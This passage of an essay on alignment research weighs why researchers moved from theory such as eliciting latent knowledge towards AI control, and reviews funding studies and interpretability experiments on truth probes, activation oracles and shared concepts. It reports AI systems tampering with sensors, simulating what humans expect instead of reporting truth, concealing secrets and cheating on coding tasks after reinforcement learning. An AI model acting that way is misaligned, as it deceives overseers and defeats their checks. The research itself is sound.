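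Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem, because effort spent on an important problem is wasted if nobody can make progress on it. In the example, suppose every visible result is also useful. A grant yields 0.8 results in the quick agenda and 0.3 in the slow one, so if results in the two agendas are worth the same, the funder should prefer the quick agenda. The slow agenda is the better choice only if each of its results is worth more than about 2.7 times as much (0.8/0.3). The renewal rule does not take the relative worth of results into account, so it leads to the right choice only by luck.

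The reply is weaker where results are visible but not useful, such as the better autoencoder scores that Google DeepMind's interpretability team later regretted pursuing. But the team discovered the problem itself by trying the method on a practical task. Researchers in a field that rewarded only visible output would have had little reason to try this, because they could always have kept improving scores.

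Alice's failure is also weak evidence that ELK is intractable. Suppose the slow agenda is initially equally likely to be tractable, with the 0.3 chance of a result per grant, or hopeless. One failed grant lowers the probability that it is tractable from 50% to 41%, and ten independent failures lower it to about 3%. A funder would therefore have too little reason to abandon the agenda after one failure, but enough after ten. If all ten researchers tried versions of the same idea, however, their failures would count for much less.

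Leo Gao, commenting on the post, said that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. The reviewer concluded that Wentworth was holding alignment to a very high standard. This is a good answer to the complaint that most alignment research is useless, since a field can succeed with many Bobs in it, but it answers the selection model less completely. That model gives a reason to worry about the few who do good work, because funders can't easily tell one who starts out in Alice's position from someone who will never get anywhere.

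Some people prefer experiments for a reason unrelated to deadlines or visible results. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses scepticism about ARC's work on heuristic arguments, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably go the same way. A researcher who agrees might leave theory even with long timelines and a patient funder. Any comparison of short timelines and selection for quick results as explanations for leaving theory has to allow for this third one.

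### The separate claim about avoiding hard problems

Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything. His third character, Carol, also begins with ELK. She notices that an AI system could tamper with its sensors, which in extreme cases would make problems undetectable, so researchers could no longer find a fault, fix it and try again. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on accurate sensor feedback. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, and she turns back to something easier.

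In his account, Carol finds her reasons afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and claim the problem is impossible without it. She may say that an easier version is useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will hopefully solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her behave as if her work is useful.

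Longer grants might have kept people like Alice, who faced the hard problem and understood it, in the field until one of them found a way to make progress, but Carol would avoid the problem however long her grant was. Wentworth therefore proposed recruiting different people, with roughly the abilities of a physics postdoc, because in his experience physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to begin. He wanted them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blamed the current situation mainly on recruitment through effective altruism student clubs, which in his view attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates.

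The reviewer who defended tractability said, without giving figures, that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme that many newcomers to alignment attend. If newcomers are better trained than Wentworth supposed, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for Carol's behaviour. This doesn't affect the selection model, because a funder who wants quick results will also stop paying a well-trained person who doesn't produce them.

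The claim about Carol is also hard to test. According to Wentworth, people who avoid a hard problem can always find a rationalization, and will find another if argued out of the first. If so, no reason a researcher gives could count against the claim. One rationalization on his list, that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems, is also a central argument for control. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on whether Carol arrived at it by flinching. Another reviewer found the description of flinching insightful but thought people with good research taste could also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the central problem directly.

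### Selection for output in other sciences

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) formally models a similar process. It simulates 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. In the main runs, each laboratory detects 80% of the true ones. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, and more effort means fewer studies. A new finding earns credit only if it is positive, because journals in the model don't publish negative results about new hypotheses. At every step, an old laboratory closes and a new one replaces it. The new laboratory inherits its methods, with small random changes, from the laboratory with the most credit among ten picked at random.

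The simulated scientists never cheat or change methods to publish more. The first two rows of this table give values that Smaldino and McElreath used to compare two kinds of laboratory, and the other rows follow from them.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in each period | 0.625 | 0.765 |
| Chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false | 5% | 20% |
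| Publishable results in 100 periods | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| True discoveries among them | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of publishable results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The low-effort laboratory publishes about 2.5 times as much, and most of its published findings are false. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, but nobody can tell them apart from the false ones. Laboratories with more credit have more successors, so effort fell throughout the simulations and false discoveries became more common.

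Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In some runs, half of all studies were replications, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the points it had gained by publishing it. Effort still eventually fell to the minimum. Some careless laboratories were lucky enough not to be caught, and these had the highest scores, so they started a disproportionate share of the new laboratories.

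Smaldino and McElreath also collected real data on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. They combined 44 reviews of papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and showed no sign of improving, although methodologists had complained about low power throughout the period. This is consistent with selection, but Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged that the data were too sparse to establish the cause.

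The model supports one part of Wentworth's argument, that a whole field can drift in a direction nobody intended because newcomers copy the habits of whoever succeeded before them. In the renewal example, newcomers protected the slow agenda, but copying removes that protection. If newcomers choose agendas in proportion to the researchers who remain on each, the ratio of quick to slow researchers grows by a factor of 2.7 every round, even if the field is expanding.

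But these laboratories differ in how carefully they test hypotheses, and Wentworth's complaint is about which problems people choose. Smaldino and McElreath didn't simulate that choice, though they suggest in their discussion that people who work on difficult problems for years before publishing may end up without jobs. Replication wouldn't help with this either, since all of Bob's results might replicate perfectly. They also point out that careers rarely depend on publication volume alone. The importance of the topic and the esteem of colleagues count too, and in some fields these may be enough to keep standards up.

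### Patient and impatient funding in biomedicine

Evidence about how researchers choose problems comes from biomedical research, where two large American funders have very different rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) have short review cycles, deliverables agreed in advance and renewal policies that are unforgiving of failure.

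In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the careers of HHMI investigators with those of NIH-funded scientists. A simple comparison would be misleading because HHMI chooses outstanding people, who might do well under any funder. Azoulay and his colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier records resembled those of HHMI investigators. They also compared changes in each group's output over time, not just its level. HHMI investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than the control group, and their research moved towards new subjects.

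HHMI investigators had both more hits and more flops, according to a summary by Stephan and Franzoni (2023). We would expect both if the investigators took more risks, but fewer flops if HHMI had merely picked better scientists. Stephan and Franzoni cautioned, however, that the difference might come from how HHMI selects people, from its longer grants, or from its not demanding early results. An alignment funder would have a reason to copy HHMI's terms only if the longer grants or the lack of pressure for early results made the difference.

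The study is also relevant to Carol. The scientists changed what they worked on when they got better funding terms, which suggests that some of their earlier caution was a response to funding rather than temperament. But HHMI investigators had already distinguished themselves, so the finding may not apply to a newcomer with no idea how to begin on ELK.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied renewals across 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. They used each grant's publications to measure its risk in four ways, and controlled for characteristics of the investigator, institution and grant. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth. The last column shows how many risky projects would remain for every 100 safe ones after four renewals, if both groups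 started at the same size and the same penalty applied each time.

| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall | Risky projects left per 100 safe ones after four renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes, good or bad | 9.5 | 20.5% | 40 |
| Disruption of existing knowledge | 11.1 | 24.4% | 33 |
| Departure from the investigator's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% | 52 |
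| Distance from what others in the field study | 4.0 | 9.5% | 67 |

The equivalent figure in the invented renewal example is 2. So real science does select against risk, but in this case far less strongly than a strict rule of "no result, no renewal" would. Over four renewals, this selection could still remove a third to two-thirds of the riskiest projects, compared with the safest. Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound, since the data include only projects that won a first grant. They also found that the penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research. Both are common in alignment, a young field with many new researchers.

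Novelty on its own was associated with higher renewal rates. If alignment funders behave the same way, they wouldn't have penalized control research for being new in 2023, and theory's difficulty getting funded would come from its uncertain prospects of success. Novel ideas may still fare worse when reviewers disagree about them. According to *Choose Your Moments*, funding agencies typically rely on the average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. A proposal with scores of 10, 10 and 2 out of 10 has a lower average than one with three scores of 8. Proposals in ontology identification could easily get such divided scores, since experts disagree about whether the approach can work.

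Funders still have reason to consider reviewers' judgments. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that better review scores were associated with better outcomes, even after accounting for the investigator's record. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Azoulay and Greenblatt also allow that some penalty on risk may be right, since scientists can be overconfident and public funders have to answer for failures. They suspect the penalty is excessive because it appears steeper for novel research, and because the riskier grants among those renewed went on to receive more citations in patents.

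Alignment has no good equivalent of those patents. Citations to a paper on ELK show that other researchers read it, but not that any AI system became safer. Alignment reviewers may judge research as well as biomedical reviewers do, but there is much less evidence to check this against.

### Observations that would distinguish the explanations

Other observations might help distinguish selection for quick visible results from sound prioritization, if the balance of staff can't. The next table lists three, with what each explanation predicts. The "short timelines" explanation is that researchers leave theory because they have concluded that it won't be ready in time.

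| Observation | If short timelines explain the shift | If selection for visible results explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who expect AGI late | They stay in theory more often than others | They leave about as often as others |
| Funders who tolerate failure | They back much the same work as other funders | They back more theory |
| Reasons people give for leaving theory | Deadlines | Lack of traction, or loss of funding |

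*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), from the company AE Studio, is the best available survey of alignment researchers' timelines. The roughly 125 alignment researchers who responded generally did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly believed that the alignment community generally did.

This only somewhat weakens the explanation based on timelines. Someone who thinks AGI will probably take longer than five years may still consider an earlier date likely enough to favour quick work. A figure for the whole field also doesn't show whether theorists expected AGI later than control researchers did. And a survey of alignment researchers leaves out anyone who, like Alice, has already left the field.

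A newcomer who mistakenly thinks everyone else in the field expects AGI very soon may choose a project that will look useful on a short schedule, because those colleagues will decide whether to hire or fund them. Short timelines would then influence the field even though most of its members don't expect them. If asked, the newcomer might well mention deadlines, even though the choice wasn't based on a careful estimate of them.

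*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, another account of the same survey, reports that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. The first view could simply reflect a hard problem. The second fits better with selection for quick results, since it suggests that many researchers thought the field had neglected approaches that could work. It doesn't show whether those approaches were theoretical.

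Alignment offers little evidence on whether funders favour quick, visible results. The UK AI Security Institute funds theory as well as control, but that doesn't show whether it tolerates failure. Stronger evidence comes from biomedicine, where scientists with a more patient funder moved towards different work.

The organisations that changed course gave lack of progress as a reason at least as often as deadlines. This doesn't show whether the field selects for quick visible results or researchers sensibly prioritize tractable problems, because a researcher would report a lack of progress in either case. These were also established organisations paying salaries, whereas the selection model is mainly about people on short grants, who have little reason to publish an explanation when they leave.

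Grantmakers could fill some of this gap with their own records, which include rejected applications. Azoulay (2023) proposed that the NIH use its records this way, and also suggested four kinds of randomized trial to provide better evidence for reforming its reviews. An alignment funder could ask applicants for their forecasts, randomly assign some of them to longer grants, and see who was still working on theory several years later. If grant length mattered as much as in the renewal example, where it raised the chance of staying from 0.8% to 76%, ten people in each group would be enough to detect the effect. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, about the size of the larger NIH penalties, the funder would need several hundred people in each group, but the theoretical agendas have at most a few dozen in total.

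## Experiments on whether language models share human concepts

Researchers may also have turned away from ontology identification because it began to seem less urgent. The diamond maximizer had to find diamonds in a world model that was not derived from human concepts. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and use words such as "diamond" and "robber" correctly in almost any conversation. If these models already have human concepts, there may be little left to translate. This explanation does not depend on short timelines or a bias towards quick results, and experiments can partly test it.

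### The argument that human concepts come by default

A model can use a word correctly in most sentences without having exactly the same concept people do, so fluency alone is weak evidence that it shares human concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay on a University of Chicago website, discusses the view that learning a natural language may simply be learning the ontology its words express, and accepts parts of it.

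The strongest version adds a reason why the concepts should also be easy to find. A network that predicts the next word of a story about a theft does better if it tracks where the diamond is. The variables it uses will probably correspond closely to words, because it has to predict words. If the structure of the world also favours certain concepts, as researchers on natural abstractions suppose, a network trained on other data would learn similar ones. The direct translator in ELK would then need only a short mapping from the network's variables to words, and ordinary training might find it.

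Perhaps translating between ontologies is hard in theory but easy in practice, as learning is. Theorems in machine learning show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable worlds, yet learning works well because the actual world is orderly.

Many people already rely on something like this argument. Arb Research's 2025 review included the assumption that models learn a "fundamentally humanish ontology" when describing how routine post-training is supposed to make AI safe. That doesn't show that the assumption led anyone to leave theory, and none of the organisations that explained why they changed course gave it as a main reason.

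Learning from human text also has a drawback. ELK's human simulator once seemed complex because it had to contain a whole model of human inference. A language model already contains much of such a model, since predicting what people write requires predicting their beliefs, including mistaken ones. The same training therefore produces both the concepts a translator needs and most of what a simulator needs. A model could have exactly our concept of a diamond and still answer questions about diamonds with what we would expect to hear.

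The argument is also stronger for some concepts than for others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of perceptible things, such as dogs, will stay much the same as AI improves, because there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People have replaced their own ideas about fundamental physics several times, and a system beyond human ability would probably go further. It might also invent concepts for particular tasks, as people invented the concept of a pawn for chess. AI systems are therefore least likely to share human concepts by default in advanced science, where people would most want to rely on their answers.

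### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for both. They subtracted the average activity for each type of statement so that a probe couldn't just detect the word "yes". The probe assigns a probability p⁺ to the first statement and p⁻ to the second, and training minimizes

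(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to both and so doesn't indicate which is true.

Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. It also remained accurate when the researchers prompted the model to give wrong answers. The method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true, but one known answer is enough to identify it. This encouraged people working on ELK, because the method didn't depend on human judgements that might be wrong.

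A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the objective doesn't single out truth. Suppose half of the questions end in the irrelevant word "banana" and the other half in "shed". A probe can ignore the answers and track the last word:

| Last word | True answer | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Banana probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
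|---|---|---|---|
| banana | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| banana | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| shed | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| shed | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss in every row, and so would a similar probe for any other yes-or-no property of the questions. This matters because training can find a probe for something other than truth. When the researchers added such words to real questions, the trained probes sorted the questions by the added word. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, the probes tended to track that opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

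The results show that consistency isn't enough to find truth in the model's activity, but not that truth is missing from it. They also don't show that the method usually fails on ordinary questions, because the distracting features were deliberately made prominent.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used labels to train its probes, but tested the probes where the model's own answers were unreliable. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on prompts without the name and checked whether the probes still tracked the truth on prompts with it. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. An anomaly detector, based on the same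 idea as ARC's plan, flagged untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

The 75% figure matters most for ELK, because people would have to train a reporter on questions they can answer and then use it on harder ones. The result is encouraging, but these models may be unusually easy to read because they had learned a crude rule for giving wrong answers on top of what they already knew. In a model that learned to mislead people over a long training run, the knowledge and the deception might be less separate.

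### Whether different models converge

If the world's structure leads learners to certain concepts, models trained on different kinds of data should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, even between models of text and models of images. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the picture's caption, and the ten pictures that a vision model represented as most similar to the picture itself. Their score was the share of captions in the first list whose pictures were in the second. More capable language models scored higher.

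The scores were low in absolute terms. A language model with three billion parameters and the vision model DINOv2 scored 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance, meaning their two lists of ten had an average of 1.35 items in common.

Some of the wider evidence for convergence came from how researchers measured it. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), larger models can seem more alike even if they share nothing. Some measures of the overall shape of two representations give higher scores as the number of dimensions grows. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d independent dimensions, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, gives roughly d/(n + d) on n inputs, or about 0.5 with 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and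 report the best match, which gives two 40-layer models 1,600 chances to score high by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall shape then disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close to each other, but not in how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

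Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the surviving agreement may be coarse. Ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small, two models may both match one car with another only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and that for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Size alone did not cause the fall, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between text and images was stable only if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%.

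Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether alignment with vision models kept rising in newer ones. It levelled off when they judged the language models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment scores less well than the average of those scores would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so they couldn't rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve together.

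Captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer ones would improve agreement between text and image models. They wrote captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Agreement improved but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of similarities, text and image models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The language models agreed with one another almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for the fine ordering of pictures within a category.

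These experiments compare AI systems with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about human concepts. The close agreement among language models is encouraging for ontology identification, because a translation for one might work for others. But these models learned from much the same internet text, so their agreement may come from shared data rather than the structure of the world. Low similarity doesn't prove that a concept is missing, because translation can still be possible between systems that group things differently, as it is between human languages.

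The newer results weaken the hope that greater capability alone will lead models to draw fine distinctions the way humans do. Recognizing that a picture contains a gemstone requires only a broad category, but ELK depends on fine distinctions, such as telling a diamond from a good fake.

### Asking questions of a model's internal activity

Other researchers have tried to build something close to ELK's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model, the oracle, to take the original model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it had to say what instructions the original model was following, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after a stretch of activity.

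The researchers then applied the oracle to models that concealed information. One group had been trained to help a user guess a word without ever saying it. Another model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle had not been trained on activity from any of these models.

| Hidden information | Oracle's accuracy | Best earlier interpretability method |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
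| Coded instruction | 59% | 52% |

On the three secret-keeping tests, including one about the user's gender, the oracle beat every earlier method that used the model's internals. On two of the three tests, it also matched or beat the best prompt-only method.

A more revealing test used 100 invented people. The researchers taught models six facts about each person, such as a favourite food, then gave the oracle the model's activity from a prompt that contained only the person's name. For three openly available models, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right, up from about 5% without training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it got 35%. The openly available models could state more than 80% of the facts when asked directly. But the facts may not have been present in the activity when the model read only a name, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

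The test with invented people was meant to rule out text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text that the model was reading and answers from that. Such an oracle would seem to read the model's knowledge but would reveal nothing that a person couldn't infer from the text. In the notation used earlier for ELK, it recovers v from z and reports h(v), as a human simulator does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as a reason these oracles are hard to evaluate. It suggests improvements including better conversational training data and activity from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task.

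Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledged that their oracle often guesses wrong and answers even when it has little basis for an answer, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. This is tolerable when researchers can compare the answer with the planted secret. Without such a check, they can't distinguish a confident guess from an answer the oracle read from the model.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

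In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a method that involves less guesswork, called the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated how a small change in activity at one layer would alter the model's later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. They used this to find a direction in the model's internal activity for each entry in its vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the entry at some point. Applied to new activity, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is likely to produce, including some that never appear in its output.

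For example, the model completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

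This is stronger evidence for human concepts than a successful probe, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Here the model seems to reason with something that functions as "spider". The researchers also replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts that asked about a capital, a language or a continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. A single representation served several purposes, as a concept should. But on a larger set of countries, months, animals and number words, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges of number words worked poorly. Either the model does small arithmetic outside the part that the lens can read, or its working concept of a small number doesn't match the word for it.

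It is less clear how much of the model's processing takes this form. A few lens directions never reconstructed more than 10% of the total variation in its activity. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of particular concepts into the part these directions could reconstruct and the rest. The first part carried only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%.

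When given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in that language, the model named García Márquez. After the researchers used the lens to exchange "Spanish" for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. So the model used information about the language in two ways, and the lens could alter only one of them. A reporter that read only the part the lens could name could describe that part accurately and still miss what controls the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warned that misaligned behaviour may not show up in the lens if training reinforces it until it becomes automatic.

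The method can't test for alien concepts, because it can only return entries in the model's vocabulary, which are mostly words and parts of words that people use. Even a phrase such as "prompt injection" appears as separate words. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who couldn't tell whether these were noise, concepts without a short name, or content they failed to recognize. An alien concept might produce similar readouts.

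The lens did find human words for some undesirable tendencies that arose in training. In one experiment, a model first read documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes rather than imitating text. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" became prominent after the model read the documents, and more so after the reinforcement learning. Training on outcomes therefore did not move the relevant concepts out of human language in this case. Later safety training weakened the signal, although the model still misbehaved on some coding tasks. The signal could have weakened because there was less deception or because the remaining deception was harder to read.

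### The limit set by known answers

All these experiments rely on answers that the researchers had or could look up. Mallen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, Karvonen and colleagues knew the secret word, and Gurnee and colleagues knew how many legs an ant has. ELK is about questions whose answers people don't have and can't look up. A method can do badly on these even if it does well on every question that researchers can check, much as Google DeepMind's probes based on autoencoders did well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones.

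Experiments can get closer to ELK by withholding the correct answers during training and using them only for grading. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When the researchers added a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Mallen and colleagues' test on harder questions is similar, because the probe's training labels covered only easier ones.

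The next table shows what such a design can rule out, assuming that the model itself represents the correct answer. Besides the two reporters from ELK, it includes a third that simulates the experimenters instead of the weaker supervisor.

| Reporter | Supervisor knows the answer | Only the experimenters know it | Nobody knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Right | Right | Right |
| Simulates the supervisor | Right | Wrong | Unreliable |
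| Simulates the experimenters | Right | Right | Unreliable |

Hidden answers can expose a reporter that copies the supervisor's mistakes, because it fails in the middle column, but they can't expose one that simulates better-informed people. Such a reporter is plausible, since language models are trained on a great deal of expert writing. The OpenAI researchers had a related concern that GPT-4 had been trained on human text about the tasks in their tests, which might make its knowledge easier to elicit than knowledge no human has expressed. They also thought that future models might be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

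Some experiments do involve abilities that people lack. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models produce labels that were consistent with one another and then trained the models on them. On tasks where models far exceed people, this worked better than training on human labels. The researchers could still grade the results because they had correct answers from another source. The method also works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model, a problem similar to the banana probe's. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the lens displayed a protein's function while the model read only its sequence. Few people could identify the function from the sequence at a glance, but scientists already knew it.

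The best example of people learning something new from a network's internal activity comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned without human games. After four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, they found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often. So people can sometimes acquire a concept that a machine developed on its own. But the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn, and the grandmasters could follow each line of play and judge where it led, whereas the guards in ELK's vault example have no comparable way to find out whether the diamond is real.

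Causal experiments partly overcome the limit. Researchers can exchange one concept for another and learn what a model relies on without knowing whether its belief is true. Such an experiment could reveal that a reporter's answer is unrelated to what guides the model's actions. But researchers recognized the spider direction by its effects on sentences they already understood, so the method doesn't establish what an unfamiliar representation means.

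Researchers could also record a model's answers to open scientific questions and grade them once scientists settle them. But a wrong answer might be an honest mistake, and a right one might be a good guess at what scientists were about to conclude. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need to know what the model represented as true, which is the problem they set out to solve. None of the experiments described here confirms a reading of something that no human knew or could check.

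### How much less effort the results justify

The chance that models learn human concepts by default could in principle justify the shift to control work, even without short timelines. In the invented example from the discussion of deadlines, control work was worth 0.8 and ontology work was worth 1.5 × (1 − s), where s is the chance of a short deadline. Suppose there is also a probability d that default learning solves the problem, so that ontology work adds nothing. Ontology work is then worth 1.5 × (1 − s) × (1 − d). If s is 30%, control work is worth more once d exceeds about 24%. If s is zero, control work is worth more once d exceeds about 47%.

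The experiments support very different values of d for different parts of the problem. For everyday concepts in current language models, d is high. Gurnee and colleagues' exchanges are good evidence that these models reason with concepts that work much like our "spider" and "France". Little work remains to show only that a language model can have such concepts, so the field can reasonably put less effort into that question than it might have planned to in 2015.

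There is very little support for raising d for honest answers to questions that people can't check. Mallen and colleagues' result on harder questions supports raising it, but consistency failed to single out truth, oracles guess when they have little information, and agreement between text and image models breaks down on fine distinctions. These findings don't prove that honest reporting is unlikely to arise by default, but nobody has measured a probability to put into the formula, and anyone who assumes a high one is relying on an analogy with easier cases.

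The timing also weakens the case that default learning justified the early part of the shift. By the end of 2023, when Redwood published its first paper on control, the most promising method for finding truth without labels had just met a serious objection. The strongest experimental evidence for shared concepts came in 2025 and 2026. Someone who left ontology identification in 2023 because models seemed to use human concepts may have been partly right, but had little evidence beyond the models' fluency.

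The results support changing the work more than shrinking it. Researchers now have models whose concepts they can exchange and query, which Christiano and colleagues lacked in 2021, and they can test proposed translations on increasingly hard questions. But these tests can't check a translation on questions whose answers people don't know. To rely on it there, researchers would need a reason why the correspondence between concepts must continue to hold. Theorems about shared latents are one attempt to provide such a reason.

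## What the theory of abstraction has established

The few researchers who kept working on theories of abstraction after 2022 have made progress, most of it in 2025 and 2026. John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about when one agent's concepts must determine another's. Sam Eisenstat published a second theory of concepts. ARC found a way to predict the average output of some untrained networks with less computation than it takes to run them. None of these results yet applies to a network that has learned anything complicated.

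### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different latent variables, so agents that agree on predictions may not share concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can still be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's.

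Their answer depends on two conditions. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over these parts if it satisfies both:

- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

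The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to satisfying both mediation and redundancy. If two regions of the gas are far apart and each contains a vast number of molecules, measuring either region gives the temperature (redundancy). Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one region don't help predict those in the other (mediation). A complete list of the motions in the first region would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could work it out from the second region.

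Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two witnesses each report a coin flip correctly 90% of the time. The true result mediates between their reports, but neither report reveals it with certainty. No other variable does better. Since every combination of reports is possible, only a constant can always be recovered from either one. Natural latents therefore tend to exist where each part of the observations contains a lot of evidence about the same thing.

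### Why a full explanation must contain a natural latent

The exact theorem has a short proof. Suppose Alice has a variable Λ′ that she can recover from either part, and Bob has any variable Λ that makes the parts independent. Fix a value of Bob's variable, and let p be the probability that Alice's variable then has some particular value v. Then

p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | Λ)
= P(f₁(X₁) = v | Λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = v | Λ)
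= p × p

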